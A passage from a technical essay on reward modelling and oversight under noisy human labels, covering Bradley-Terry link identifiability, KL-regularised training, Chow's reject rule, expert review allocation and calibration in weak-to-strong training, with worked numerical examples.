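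Suppose every response has a true reward. The input is now a prompt with two responses, the clean label is the response with the higher true reward, and the noisy label is the annotator's choice. The input determines the clean label, so η is always 0 or 1. If annotators choose the better response more than half the time for every pair, the one-half result applies, and unlimited comparisons are enough to learn which response in each pair is better. They may not be enough to learn the size of the difference in reward, or gap. The clean labels contain no information about the size of the gap, so it has to be inferred from the annotators' errors, which may be rarer when the gap is larger.

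### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models assume an exact relation between the gap and the error rate. In the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, the probability that an annotator chooses response a over response b is

P(a chosen over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))),

where r is the true reward. The function on the right is the logistic link, which turns a difference in reward into the probability of preferring one response. Suppose a prompt has three responses: a poor one with reward 0, a fair one with reward 1 and a good one with reward 3.

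| Pair | Reward gap | Better response chosen |
|---|---|---|
| fair and poor | 1 | 73.1% |
| good and fair | 2 | 88.1% |
| good and poor | 3 | 95.3% |

The flip rate is 1/(1 + e^|gap|), the same formula as in Du and Cai's example, with the gap in place of the score.

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) assume that each annotator adds a personal bias to the reward of each response and chooses the response with the larger total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. If it follows a normal distribution, they follow Thurstone's 1927 model, which has a slightly different link function.

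If the company knows that the link is logistic, it can calculate the reward gap between two responses from how often annotators choose each one. When they choose the better response with probability p, the gap is ln(p/(1 − p)), so 73.1% corresponds to a gap of 1. Unlimited comparisons therefore determine every reward up to an additive constant, which can differ between prompts if annotators only compare responses to the same prompt.

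In practice, the company rarely has enough comparisons of any one pair to estimate p. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot arena in which people compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times. Each model took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average, whereas a response in a reward-modelling dataset usually appears in only one. A reward model must therefore predict the reward of a response from comparisons of similar responses. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network's estimates converge to the true rewards, up to a constant, if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the choice probabilities vary smoothly with the features of the responses, and training comes close to the best fit.

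Their bound on the error in the rewards is loose for pairs on which annotators almost always agree. The size of a reward gap is estimated from how often annotators err, and on these pairs they rarely do. A gap of 6 gives 99.75% agreement and a gap of 7 gives 99.91%, so telling them apart takes thousands of comparisons.

### When the link is unknown

Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model but then press the wrong button in 10% of comparisons, chosen at random. A company that still assumes the logistic link would infer the following gaps:

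| Pair | True gap | Better response chosen | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| fair and poor | 1 | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| good and fair | 2 | 80.5% | 1.42 |
| good and poor | 3 | 86.2% | 1.83 |

These gaps can't all be right, because 0.78 and 1.42 add up to 2.20, not 1.83. When a noisy verifier marks single answers, constant flip rates shrink all differences in expected reward by the same factor. With comparisons, the flips change the choice probabilities, and converting those probabilities to reward gaps with the logistic formula shrinks larger gaps by a larger proportion.

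A reward model has to give each response a single number, so it cannot fit all three pairs exactly. If the pairs are equally common, the best logistic fit gives rewards of 0, 0.69 and 2.00. These are close to two thirds of the true rewards, so in this example the wrong link mainly affects the scale.

Kallus asks what a company could recover if it assumed only that the same increasing link connects gaps to choices for all pairs. As in other single-index models, the company could apply any increasing transformation to the gaps and change the link to compensate.

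But gaps must add up. For any three responses to a prompt, the gap between the best and the worst equals the sum of the two gaps in between. Suppose the company finds rewards that fit all the choices, and let m be the increasing function that turns each fitted gap into the true one. If two neighbouring fitted gaps are u and v, the fitted gap across both is u + v. The true gaps must add up as well, so

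m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

This is Cauchy's functional equation, and its only increasing solutions are m(u) = a·u with a > 0. The true rewards therefore equal a times the fitted ones, plus a constant for each prompt.

If we add a fourth response with reward 2, annotators choose the fair response over the poor one, the new one over the fair one, and the good one over the new one, each 68.5% of the time. Because the link is increasing, equal percentages mean equal reward gaps. The three steps from poor to good are therefore equal, whatever the link is, with the fair response one step above the poor one and the good response three steps above it. The length of a step remains unknown, because rewards of 0, 2, 4 and 6 with a more gradual link would produce the same choices.

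Without the fourth response, the percentages would show only that good is further above fair than fair is above poor. With a suitable link, rewards of 0 for poor, 1 for fair and 100 for good would fit them. Kallus's theorem requires a rich set of comparisons. For every gap within the range of the rewards and every small step up or down from it, some prompt must have three responses with those gaps, and annotators must compare all three pairs.

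### When the error rate varies freely between pairs

If each pair can have its own error rate, adding up the gaps no longer helps. The percentages for the poor, fair and good responses would also fit rewards of 0, 1 and 1.1, with annotators erring 31.5% of the time on fair and poor, 19.5% on good and fair, and 13.8% on good and poor. All three rates are below one half, so the order is still right. No shared link could produce these percentages from those rewards, because annotators would be choosing more consistently between good and fair, whose rewards differ by 0.1, than between fair and poor, whose rewards differ by 1.

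As under Manski's zero-median assumption, we can then learn from the comparisons only which response in each pair is better, unless the rewards are linear in known features. Kallus points out that even in the linear case, leaving the error rates free makes the weights harder to estimate. Halving the error in the weights takes about 4 times as many comparisons with a shared link function, and about 8 times as many with Manski's estimator.

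Which assumption fits human annotators is an empirical question. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators make more mistakes when two responses are closer in reward. They base this on psychological research but don't test it on people who compare AI responses. The assumption is plausible on average, but a shared link also requires that all pairs with the same reward gap have the same error rate.

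A reward model trained on noisy comparisons could rank responses correctly but misjudge the gaps between them. Suppose one prompt asks for a technical proof, and one of two responses has a true reward 3 points higher because its argument is sound. Annotators can barely follow either proof, so they choose the sound one only 52.5% of the time. Another prompt asks for a date. Both responses are right, but one has a true reward 0.1 points higher because its layout is slightly better, and annotators prefer it 95.3% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model would infer a gap of 0.1 for the proofs and 3 for the dates, the reverse of the true gaps.

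The company could detect some violations of a shared link. For three responses to the same prompt, such a link implies that annotators agree at least as often on the best and the worst as on either of the closer pairs. If they agree less often, the error rates must depend on something other than the gap. The company can't check the proofs against the dates this way, because the two prompts have no response in common. It could do so by having annotators compare responses across prompts, if they can judge whether a proof answers its question better than a date answers another.

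### Why error-free comparisons reveal less

If annotators never made mistakes, they would always choose the better of two responses. Rewards of 0, 1 and 3 would produce exactly the same choices as rewards of 0, 1 and 1.1, so the company could learn only the order. If annotators instead make mistakes as the Bradley-Terry model describes, the company could learn the gaps between rewards from unlimited choices.

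*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) covers agents that act over many steps and annotators who compare sequences of actions. It proves that unlimited noisy comparisons following the Bradley-Terry model, between sequences of any length, determine the reward of every step that can occur. Error-free comparisons of the same sequences never determine the scale of the rewards. In some environments, they also leave open every change that preserves the order of the rewards for single steps and keeps zero at zero.

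The errors help only because their frequency depends on the gap between the two responses. If an annotator makes more mistakes on close pairs, the error rate indicates how close a pair is. Randomly flipping 10% of an error-free annotator's choices would give the company no new information, because the better response would win 90% of comparisons whatever the gap. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends very heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

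### Learning the order from noisy choices

If a reward model will be used only to rank responses, the sizes of the gaps between its scores don't matter. Sun and colleagues therefore propose order consistency as the goal, which means that the model gives the higher score to whichever response has the higher true reward. They assume that the probability of an annotator choosing the better response depends only on the gap in true reward, and rises from one half towards 1 as that gap grows. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models are special cases.

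They then prove that a model that agrees with the annotators is also likely to have the order right. Suppose the model agrees with the annotators in at least a share 1 − δε of comparisons, where δ is between 0 and 1 and ε is below 0.15. Suppose also that on all but a share κ of pairs, annotators are right with probability at least √(1 − 3ε + ε²) + ε. The model then orders at least a share

1 − 4ε − κ − δ

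of pairs correctly.

These conditions are demanding. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the model must agree with the annotators 99.75% of the time, and the annotators must be right at least 97.3% of the time on nearly every pair. The theorem then guarantees that the model orders at least 75% of pairs correctly, minus κ. Adding the model's disagreement rate to the annotators' error rate gives a better guarantee, 97.1% minus κ. The theorem guarantees better-than-chance accuracy only if the model agrees with the annotators in over 98.4% of comparisons.

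Comparisons are usually much noisier than that. According to a calculation in the same paper, if gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model choose the better response only 67% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2, they do so 78% of the time. No model can predict random mistakes, so 78% is also the highest possible agreement with their choices on new comparisons, and the theorem doesn't apply.

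The argument behind the one-half result still works. If annotators choose the better response in a pair with probability p, ordering that pair wrongly lowers a model's chance of agreeing with them by 2p − 1. Suppose the gaps have a standard deviation of 2 and the model agrees with the annotators 77% of the time, one point below the maximum. The model then orders at most about 13% of pairs wrongly. It reaches that figure only if all its mistakes are on pairs with gaps below 0.32, where choosing the worse response does little harm.

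Annotators label pairs more accurately when the gap in reward is larger, so Sun and colleagues suggest asking them to compare responses to different prompts, which tend to differ more in reward. They prove that this raises the share of correct labels under certain assumptions, including that accuracy depends on the gap in the same way across prompts. But for learning the sizes of the gaps, by their bound, pairs that are close in reward are better. So the best pairs to compare depend on whether the company needs the order of the responses or the sizes of the gaps.

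### Is the order enough?

Ranking the responses correctly is enough for best-of-n sampling, in which a system generates n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. From the poor, fair and good responses, the system would return the good one whether the rewards were 0, 1 and 3 or 0, 1 and 1.1.

The order is not enough for the usual kind of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also limits how far the trained system moves from its starting point, the reference policy. The method maximises average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy. The number β is called the temperature. The best policy gives a response y the probability

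π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β),

where π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives the three responses equal probability and β is 1. The order-preserving rewards 0, 1 and 1.1 then lead to a very different policy:

| Rewards used in training | Poor | Fair | Good | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 2.65 |
| 0, 1, 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.75 |

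Most of this loss comes from the scale of the rewards. With rewards of 0, 1 and 1.1, the policy hardly moves from the reference policy. If the company instead lowered the temperature to β = 0.078, both policies would have the same KL divergence from the reference. The probabilities would then be 0.00, 0.22 and 0.78, and the average true reward would be 2.56.

Kallus uses this fact to deal with the unknown scale. His method limits the average KL divergence instead of fixing the temperature, so if all the rewards are multiplied by the same positive number, the temperature adjusts and the best policy stays the same. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the best policy either, so it is enough to know the rewards up to scale and shift.

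Knowing only which response is better can still lead to a much worse policy when the company trains on many prompts. The limit on KL divergence applies to the average over prompts, so the policy moves furthest from the reference policy on prompts where the rewards appear to differ most. For example, the true gap is 3 for the pair of proofs and 0.1 for the pair of dates. Suppose both prompts are equally common, the reference policy chooses at random and β is 1. Training on the true gaps makes the policy choose the sound proof 95.3% of the time and the better layout 52.5% of the time. If the worse response in each pair has a reward of zero, the average reward rises from 0.78 to 1.46.

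Training on the gaps inferred from the annotators reverses these percentages. The policy chooses the sound proof only 52.5% of the time, and its average reward is 0.84. It achieves 9% of the improvement possible at the same KL divergence, even though the reward model orders every pair correctly. At very low temperatures the policy would choose the better response to both prompts nearly every time, and the error in the gaps would no longer matter. But the policy would then be far from the reference policy, which the KL limit is meant to prevent.

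### Risky choices and long tasks

When actions have uncertain outcomes, as they often do, choosing well requires knowing the sizes of the rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give a simple example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. An agent can take a safe action with reward 0 or a risky one that is equally likely to win or lose, where losing has a reward of −10. If winning has a reward of 11, the risky action has an average reward of 0.5 and is the better choice. If winning has a reward of 9, the average is −0.5 and the safe action is better. In both cases, error-free annotators who compare outcomes would prefer winning to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to losing, so their choices can't determine which action the agent should take.

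In theory, errors would again help determine the size of the reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator wrongly prefers the safe outcome to winning about once in 60,000 comparisons if winning has a reward of 11, and about once in 8,100 if it has a reward of 9. But telling these rates apart takes tens of thousands of comparisons of a single pair.

Asking about gambles is more efficient. An error-free annotator could settle the matter with one answer by comparing the safe outcome with an even chance of winning or losing. Skalse and colleagues prove that error-free comparisons between all such gambles determine the total rewards of the possible sequences of actions up to scale and a constant. But people would have to judge the gambles correctly, which may be harder than judging outcomes.

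Knox and colleagues propose a different solution, in which annotators judge decisions instead of outcomes. They define the regret of an action as how much worse it is, on average, than the best available action. If the risky action is the right choice, its regret is zero even when it loses. They prove that an unlimited number of preferences based on regret is enough to determine which policies are best, even if annotators never make mistakes. They also asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare routes in a simple delivery game. Regret predicted these people's preferences better than the sum of rewards did.

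To judge regret, annotators must be able to recognise a good decision. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people will be less able to do this where they have less expertise. For the technical proofs, regret would be at least as hard to judge as correctness.

In tasks that can vary in length, adding an unknown constant to the reward for each step can change which policy is best. In one of Knox and colleagues' examples, an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so its best policy is to get there quickly. If annotators only compare clips of equal length, adding 2 points to every step doesn't change any comparison. But the agent would then gain 1 point per step, and its best policy would be to avoid the goal. Comparing clips of different lengths can remove this ambiguity, which is why Skalse and colleagues' Bradley-Terry result, which covers sequences of any length, leaves no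 constant undetermined. The problem doesn't arise when a reward model scores whole responses to a prompt.

### Experiments with simulated annotators

Kallus compared methods that learn the link with direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO takes the reward of a response to be proportional to the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the reference model, and assumes a logistic link. Kallus keeps this implicit reward but drops the assumption about the link, in three ways:

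- Profiled SPO (PSPO) alternates between improving the policy and fitting the best increasing link, much like the Isotron.
- Orthogonalized SPO (OSPO) estimates the link by averaging the choices made at similar gaps.
- Ranking SPO (RSPO) compares pairs with other pairs. The gap in favour of the first response should tend to be larger in comparisons where annotators chose the first response than in those where they chose the second.

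RSPO thus uses the relative sizes of gaps, which are informative only if all pairs share the same link. If error rates varied freely between pairs, only the sign of each gap would be informative.

For the first experiment, Kallus trained small neural networks on 1,000 simulated comparisons and repeated this 1,000 times for each link. The links ranged from logistic to one that is nearly flat for small gaps. At a gap of 0.5, annotators chose the better response 88% of the time with the logistic link but only 51% with the flattest, where the rate rose to 75% at a gap of 1.5 and 99% at 2.5. All the methods did well when the link was logistic. As the link became flatter, DPO got worse, while OSPO remained the best throughout. PSPO's reward was lower but hardly changed with the link. RSPO still worked well when the link departed slightly from logistic, but not when it departed a lot, because the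 practical version uses a logistic loss.

Kallus then fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on comparisons for 5,000 prompts. An existing reward model supplied the true rewards, and the choices came from the same family of links. DPO again got worse as the link moved away from logistic. The new methods degraded less, and RSPO was the most stable of them. Because the experiment had only four repetitions, Kallus recommends reading these results qualitatively.

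Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested the effect of random errors on a larger scale in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the truth to label 300,000 comparisons between responses to 1,000 prompts. For the noisy version, they drew each choice from the Bradley-Terry model, which flipped 33.6% of the labels. They trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They varied the number of candidates and measured the highest true reward that each model achieved.

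The improvement grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation with error-free labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. The results were similar when Aouad and colleagues reweighted the responses as KL-regularised training would. With noisy labels and the smallest model, a curve proportional to log M fitted very slightly better, so the experiment doesn't settle the exact form. These figures describe how reward grows with more data and don't mean that noisy labels gave as much reward as clean ones.

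The theory in the paper explains why so many errors need not change this pattern. Aouad and colleagues assume that the rewards of all responses come from the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can raise the average reward by more than

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit is the same for noisy and error-free comparisons. They also show that a method that uses only the ranking of the responses can come within a constant factor of the limit when there are enough comparisons. With Bradley-Terry noise, the constant depends on how noisy the choices are.

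This result assumes a single bell curve, unlike the example of the proofs and the dates, where the right order gave only 9% of the possible improvement. If rewards vary equally widely for every prompt, a response's rank among many others roughly indicates the size of its reward. Similarly, Kallus points out that if the company knows the shape of the distribution of gaps, the order of the gaps determines their sizes up to scale. In the example, the rewards vary thirty times as much for one prompt as for the other, and the order within each prompt does not reveal this.

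In all these experiments, the simulated annotators' error rates depended only on the gap, so the experiments don't test what happens when people find some kinds of response harder to judge than others. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences to future work.

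## Which oversight decisions need more than the right side of one half?

The company in the running example can use a score learned from fallible judgements to train a system, but it also has to decide which answers to release and which to send to an expert, and to estimate how many flawed answers get through. Some of these uses require only knowing whether η is above or below one half, while others require ranking the answers by η or knowing its value. The table compares what the company would do if it knew η with what it would do if it used the noisy posterior η̃. The four kinds of answer are again equally common.

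| Use | What it requires | With η | With η̃ in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject, equal costs | side of 0.5 | accept A, B and D | accept A, B and D |
| Release, with flaws nine times as costly | side of 0.9 | release A and D | release nothing |
| Refer to an expert at a fifth of the cost of a mistake | sides of 0.2 and 0.8 | refer B and C | refer B, C and D |
| Have experts check half of all answers | order of doubt | check B and C | check B and D |
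| Estimate the share of accepted answers that are flawed | average level | 12.7% | 35.1% |
| Weigh a proof against an automatic warning | level | 80% likely to be sound | 13% likely to be sound |

### Accept or reject

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the company only needs to know which side of one half η is on. The Bayes classifier's verdicts also remain the best ones if one mistake is a little worse than the other. In the example, this holds as long as releasing a flawed answer does between 0.67 and 2.33 times as much harm as withholding a good one. The company can't work out this range from the marks, which imply only that η is at least 0.54 for practical advice and at most 0.44 for replies to vague requests. Those bounds guarantee that the verdicts are best only for ratios between 0.79 and 1.17.

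At a ratio of nine, the company needs to know whether η exceeds 0.9. The matching cut-off on η̃ depends on the flip rate (Menon et al., Proposition 5).

### Chow's reject rule

Often an overseer can also leave a case to someone better qualified. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for doing so. Suppose a wrong verdict costs 1, and an expert review, which always finds the right verdict, costs k, where k is below one half. Accepting an answer is wrong with probability 1 − η and rejecting it is wrong with probability η. A review is worth its price only if both risks are at least k, so the company should

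accept if η > 1 − k, reject if η < k, and otherwise refer.

With more than two classes, the rule refers a case when its most likely class has a probability of at most 1 − k.

Chow's rule depends only on whether η is above or below the cut-offs k and 1 − k, not on its exact value. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that if k is 0.2, the decision is the same whether η is 0.88 or 0.96. They replace the probability estimate with two classifiers, one for each cut-off, and train them by weighting false positives and false negatives unequally. This avoids the difficulty of estimating probabilities with a large network, but it doesn't remove the effect of varying flip rates. If the two classifiers were trained on the reviewer's marks, they would learn whether η̃, rather than η, is above 0.2 and 0.8. To match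 an upper cut-off of 0.8 on η, the cut-off on η̃ would have to be 0.56 for practical advice and 0.53 for proofs.

With k = 0.2, the company should accept factual answers and proofs and refer the other two kinds, at an average cost of 0.12 per answer. If it uses η̃, it also refers the proofs, and the cost rises to 0.1625. This is still lower than the cost of referring nothing, which is 0.195.

The mistake in this example is a needless review. Under the assumptions of the one-half result, a needed review could not have been skipped, because the noisy posterior η̃ is never further from one half than η. If η̃ is above 1 − k, so is η, and if η̃ is below k, so is η. Whenever the company decides without an expert, Chow's rule would therefore also have done so and reached the same answer.

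Using η̃ can still lead the company to order reviews that cost more than they save. At k = 0.35, it should refer only the replies to vague requests, at an average cost of 0.1825. With η̃, it would refer everything except factual answers, at an average cost of 0.275. It would do better to ignore its confidence scores and follow the Bayes classifier.

The guarantee also depends on having one cut-off on each side of one half. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form of Chow's rule that covers unequal costs. The rule refers a case for review when the expected loss of the classifier's prediction is at least the cost of a review. Suppose releasing a flawed answer costs 9, withholding a good one costs 1 and a review costs 0.6. The company should then withhold answers with η below 0.6, release those with η above 0.933 and refer the rest,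 so both cut-offs are above one half. If it applied these cut-offs to η̃, it would withhold the proofs without review, because their η̃ of 0.547 is below 0.6, even though 97% of them are sound. Its average cost would be 0.67 instead of 0.43.

When there are more than two options, a system can hand over a shortlist instead of the whole decision. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical treatments, where nobody observes which treatment would have been best for a given patient. One of its methods puts a confidence interval around each treatment's expected outcome and keeps every treatment whose upper limit is at least as high as the highest lower limit. The shortlist is only as reliable as these intervals, which depend on the values of the estimates and their uncertainty.

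### A fixed number of expert reviews

A company may have a fixed number of expert hours instead of a price per review. The benefit of reviewing an answer is then the probability that the company's own verdict is wrong, which is the smaller of η and 1 − η. The experts should start with the answers for which this probability is highest.

| Kind of answer | Doubt from η | Doubt from η̃ |
|---|---|---|
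| C: replies to vague requests | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| B: practical advice | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| A: short factual answers | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| D: long technical proofs | 0.03 | 0.453 |

If the experts can check half of all answers, they should take C and B, which lowers the error rate from 19.5% to 2%. The company uses η̃ to choose and sends them B and D instead, which lowers it only to 11.25%. Choosing answers at random would have done better, lowering it to 9.75% on average. The proofs take up half of the experts' time because the reviewer finds them hard, not because they are likely to be flawed.

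The order of η isn't quite enough for this use. The company can tell from the order and the side that practical advice is more doubtful than factual answers, but it can't compare practical advice with replies to vague requests, which lie on the other side of one half. The marks do preserve the order of doubt if the flip rate depends only on the distance of η from one half and never rises with that distance. If the experts check only answers that the company would otherwise release, the order of η is enough.

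An overseer can also use a ranking to choose training data. Uzunoğlu and colleagues gave each of a weak model's labels a trust score and trained a stronger model on the labels with the highest scores. On the MATH benchmark, the scores had an expected calibration error of 0.14, meaning they differed from the actual share of correct labels by 14 percentage points on average. Still, 95% of the selected labels were correct. On the harder problems of OMNI-MATH, the scores ranked labels almost as well, with an AUC of 0.83 compared with 0.84, but only 69% of the selected labels were correct. An overseer therefore can't tell from a good ranking how many of the top cases are right.

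### Counting flaws and combining evidence

To estimate how many flawed answers it has accepted, the company needs only the average of η over all accepted answers, so a score of 0.873 for each would give the right total. The noisy posterior gives a flawed share of 35.1%, when the true share is 12.7%. The assumptions of the one-half result guarantee only that the true share is at most 35.1%.

Chow found that one can calculate the error rate from how the share of referred cases changes with the cut-off. Suppose the company refers every answer whose doubt exceeds t and raises t from zero. When t reaches the doubt of a group of answers, the company starts to decide that group itself and gets a fraction t of it wrong. Adding up these errors as shares of all answers gives the error rate without any labels. At t = 0.2, the company decides two groups, each a quarter of all answers, with doubts of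 0.03 and 0.05, so it errs on 0.25 × 0.03 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 2% of all answers. With η̃, it decides only the factual answers, and the same calculation gives 3.5%, although the true error rate is 1.25%.

To combine a score with other evidence, the company needs the true probability that each answer is acceptable, even if it only has to accept or reject the answer. Suppose an automatic checker raises a warning for 80% of flawed answers and 10% of acceptable ones, and these rates are the same for every kind of answer. By Bayes' rule, a warning divides the odds that an answer is acceptable by 8. For a proof, the odds start at 32 to 1 and fall to about 4 to 1, so a proof with a warning is still 80% likely to be acceptable. If the company started from the noisy-label probability η̃ = 0.547 instead, it would calculate a 13% chance that the proof is acceptable and reject it.

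After a warning, an answer is more likely acceptable than not only if η was above 8/9, so it is no longer enough for the company to learn from the marks which side of 1/2 η is on. The checker still helps on balance in this example. Without it, the company errs on 19.5% of answers. With it, the company errs on 12.45% using η̃ and 9.25% using η.

The other evidence may come from more fallible judges, whose reliability is also unknown. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) studies how to weight several weak supervisors when training one student on their combined labels. The student is a linear model trained on numerical labels and scored by squared error. In one example with two supervisors, two situations have the same inputs and supervisor labels, and therefore the same students, but different true values. The best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one situation and the reverse in the other.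 Without correct labels, no procedure can keep its expected excess error below 1/4 in both situations.

Disagreement between the supervisors doesn't resolve this, because it contains no information about an error they all share. Li and Cai also show that the supervisors' accuracy can be a poor measure of how useful they are for training a student, because the student discards the errors it can't represent. In one example, two sets of supervisors both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

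### The argument that the right decision suffices

One can argue that the right side of one half is enough because most oversight ends in a yes or no, and confidence learned from noisy labels is at worst too low, so the company releases what it should and wastes some expert time. The opposing argument is that one kind of mistake usually does more harm than the other, and that a model trained on the marks is confidently wrong wherever most reviewers are wrong.

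Many decisions are binary but don't use one half as the cut-off, such as releasing an answer at 0.9, referring a case to an expert or responding to a warning. When one kind of error is worse than the other, the best cut-off moves away from one half, and how much this matters depends on how many answers lie between one half and the new cut-off. In the example, no verdict changes if one error is twice as bad as the other, but if it is nine times as bad, the Bayes classifier does worse than releasing nothing. Charoenphakdee and colleagues give medical diagnosis and product inspection as reasons to let a classifier abstain, and in both, missing a fault can easily do many times more harm than a needless check.

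The theorem that noisy confidence is cautious applies to η̃ under label-independent flips below one half, but overseers work with the scores of trained models, which can be higher than η̃. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measured language models' stated confidence in three ways. It found that models tuned to follow instructions were significantly worse calibrated than their base models in every chat format tested, and it attributes this to the later stages of training. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports that predictors trained on weak labels also tend to be less calibrated within groups of inputs than predictors trained on clean labels. That result concerns the size of the error and not its direction, so it doesn't show that such predictors are overconfident.

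The objection about wrong majorities is weaker when uncertain answers go to an expert. Suppose that a kind of answer is acceptable only 3% of the time, and that reviewers misjudge it at a rate ρ above one half. The Bayes classifier for the marks accepts all such answers. A company that applies Chow's rule to η̃ with k = 0.2 accepts them only if η̃ exceeds 0.8, which happens when ρ exceeds 82%. If 60% of reviewers are wrong, η̃ is 0.594 and the answers go to an expert. Noise in the marks moves η̃ closer to one half, which protects the company from moderately wrong majorities but also causes many needless reviews of proofs.

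Ranking answers for expert review by η̃ gives no protection when nearly all reviewers make the same mistake. At an error rate of ρ = 90%, η̃ is 0.876, so these answers look safer than factual ones and experts see them last. Error rates of about this size are possible, since reviewers missed 83% of the errors on average in the pool of medical answers that Cecil and Freedman selected largely for disagreement.

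Both sides of the argument also assume that the marks reveal the right decision in at least some cases. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* shows that they usually don't when the error rates are unknown and differ between the true classes. A company that can't rule out a lenient reviewer therefore can't rely even on whether a probability estimated from the marks is above or below one half.

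### Calibration in weak-to-strong training

A strong model trained on a weak model's labels can become more accurate than its teacher. Yao and colleagues asked whether its confidence becomes more trustworthy too. For each class, they measure how far the predicted probability is from the actual frequency of that class among inputs with the same prediction. They average this gap over inputs and add up the results for all classes. The total, the marginal calibration error (MCE), lies between 0 and 2, and with two classes it is twice the expected calibration error. They prove that

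|MCE(student) − MCE(teacher)| ≤ 2 · √(1 − e^(−d)),

where d is the average KL divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's. A student that copies its teacher exactly has d = 0 and the same calibration error. If the company's reviewer were the teacher and the student learned η̃ perfectly, the student's expected calibration error would be 0.18. To do better, it would have to depart from the teacher's predictions, which is the opposite of what training on them rewards.

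The bound is weak for a student that departs from its teacher. With two classes and d = 0.01, which is close imitation, the expected calibration errors of student and teacher can still differ by 10 percentage points. To guarantee a difference of at most one point, d would have to be about 0.0001.

Yao and colleagues tested the theory on pairs of responses from a harmlessness dataset, where the model predicts which response people preferred. They used 4,000 pairs to train the teacher models on correct labels, 4,000 for the teachers to label and 4,000 for testing. All the models were small. Four were versions of GPT-2, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, and four were Pythia models with between 70 million and 1 billion.

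More capable teachers produced more accurate students, but as the teacher grew, the student's calibration error first fell and then rose. Yao and colleagues suggest that this reflects a trade-off between the teacher's own calibration and how closely the student matches it. Larger students also tended to be worse calibrated.

They then trained the students for longer on labels from the smallest teachers, which were well calibrated, with expected calibration errors of 0.049 for Pythia-70M and 0.042 for GPT-2-Base. As the students came to resemble their teachers, they became better calibrated but less accurate, and GPT-2-XL's accuracy fell below GPT-2-Base's 90.95%. In these experiments, a company would have had to choose between more accurate decisions and better calibrated confidence. But the teachers had learned from correct labels, so the results don't show what happens when a teacher's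 confidence is as distorted as the reviewer's marks on proofs.

Some methods for improving accuracy are designed to make the student more confident. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes an extra loss term from Burns and colleagues that rounds the student's own prediction to 0 or 1 and trains the student towards the rounded value. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) finds that the student gains more over its teacher when the student's predictions are less uncertain.

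In the running example, rounding η̃ to 0 or 1 leaves every verdict unchanged and raises the expected calibration error only from 0.18 to 0.195. But the error changes from underconfidence to overconfidence. The student would assign full confidence to its verdicts on practical advice, even though 30% of that advice is flawed, and Chow's rule would never refer anything to an expert. A company that uses low confidence to trigger reviews therefore can't judge such a method by its accuracy and the size of its calibration error alone.

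Later experiments with larger models address parts of this question. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of models with 8 billion parameters, using each family's less accurate but better calibrated base model to adjust the probabilities of the instruction-tuned one. This lowered the expected calibration error by over 40% on common multiple-choice benchmarks, with no correct labels and no loss of accuracy. The paper's main guarantee assumes that the less accurate model is calibrated, though a weaker version of the guarantee allows for some error. The reviewer's marks on proofs are off by 42 points, so they are far from calibrated.

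Kong and colleagues adjusted the outputs of already trained models rather than training one model on another's labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained students of up to 14 billion parameters on weak labels, but judged them by accuracy. Neither experiment measures how a large model's calibration changes when it learns from a weaker one.

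## What extra information restores trustworthy confidence?

The reviewer's marks alone don't determine how far the noisy posterior η̃ is from the clean posterior η, so a company that needs trustworthy confidence has to get other information. The table lists the main options and what each would determine with unlimited data.

| Extra information | What it determines | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
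| Correct labels for a random sample of answers | share of acceptable answers at each score | future answers resemble the sample |
| Both flip rates at every input | η | the two rates sum to less than 1 |
| Marks from several reviewers | the flip rates, and so the share of acceptable answers at each score | reviewers err independently, at rates that don't vary with the score |
| The exact formula that turns a score into η | η and the flip rate | flips are label-independent and depend only on that score |
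| The reviewer's confidence in each mark | η | the confidence is accurate for approvals and rejections |

### Recalibrating on trusted labels

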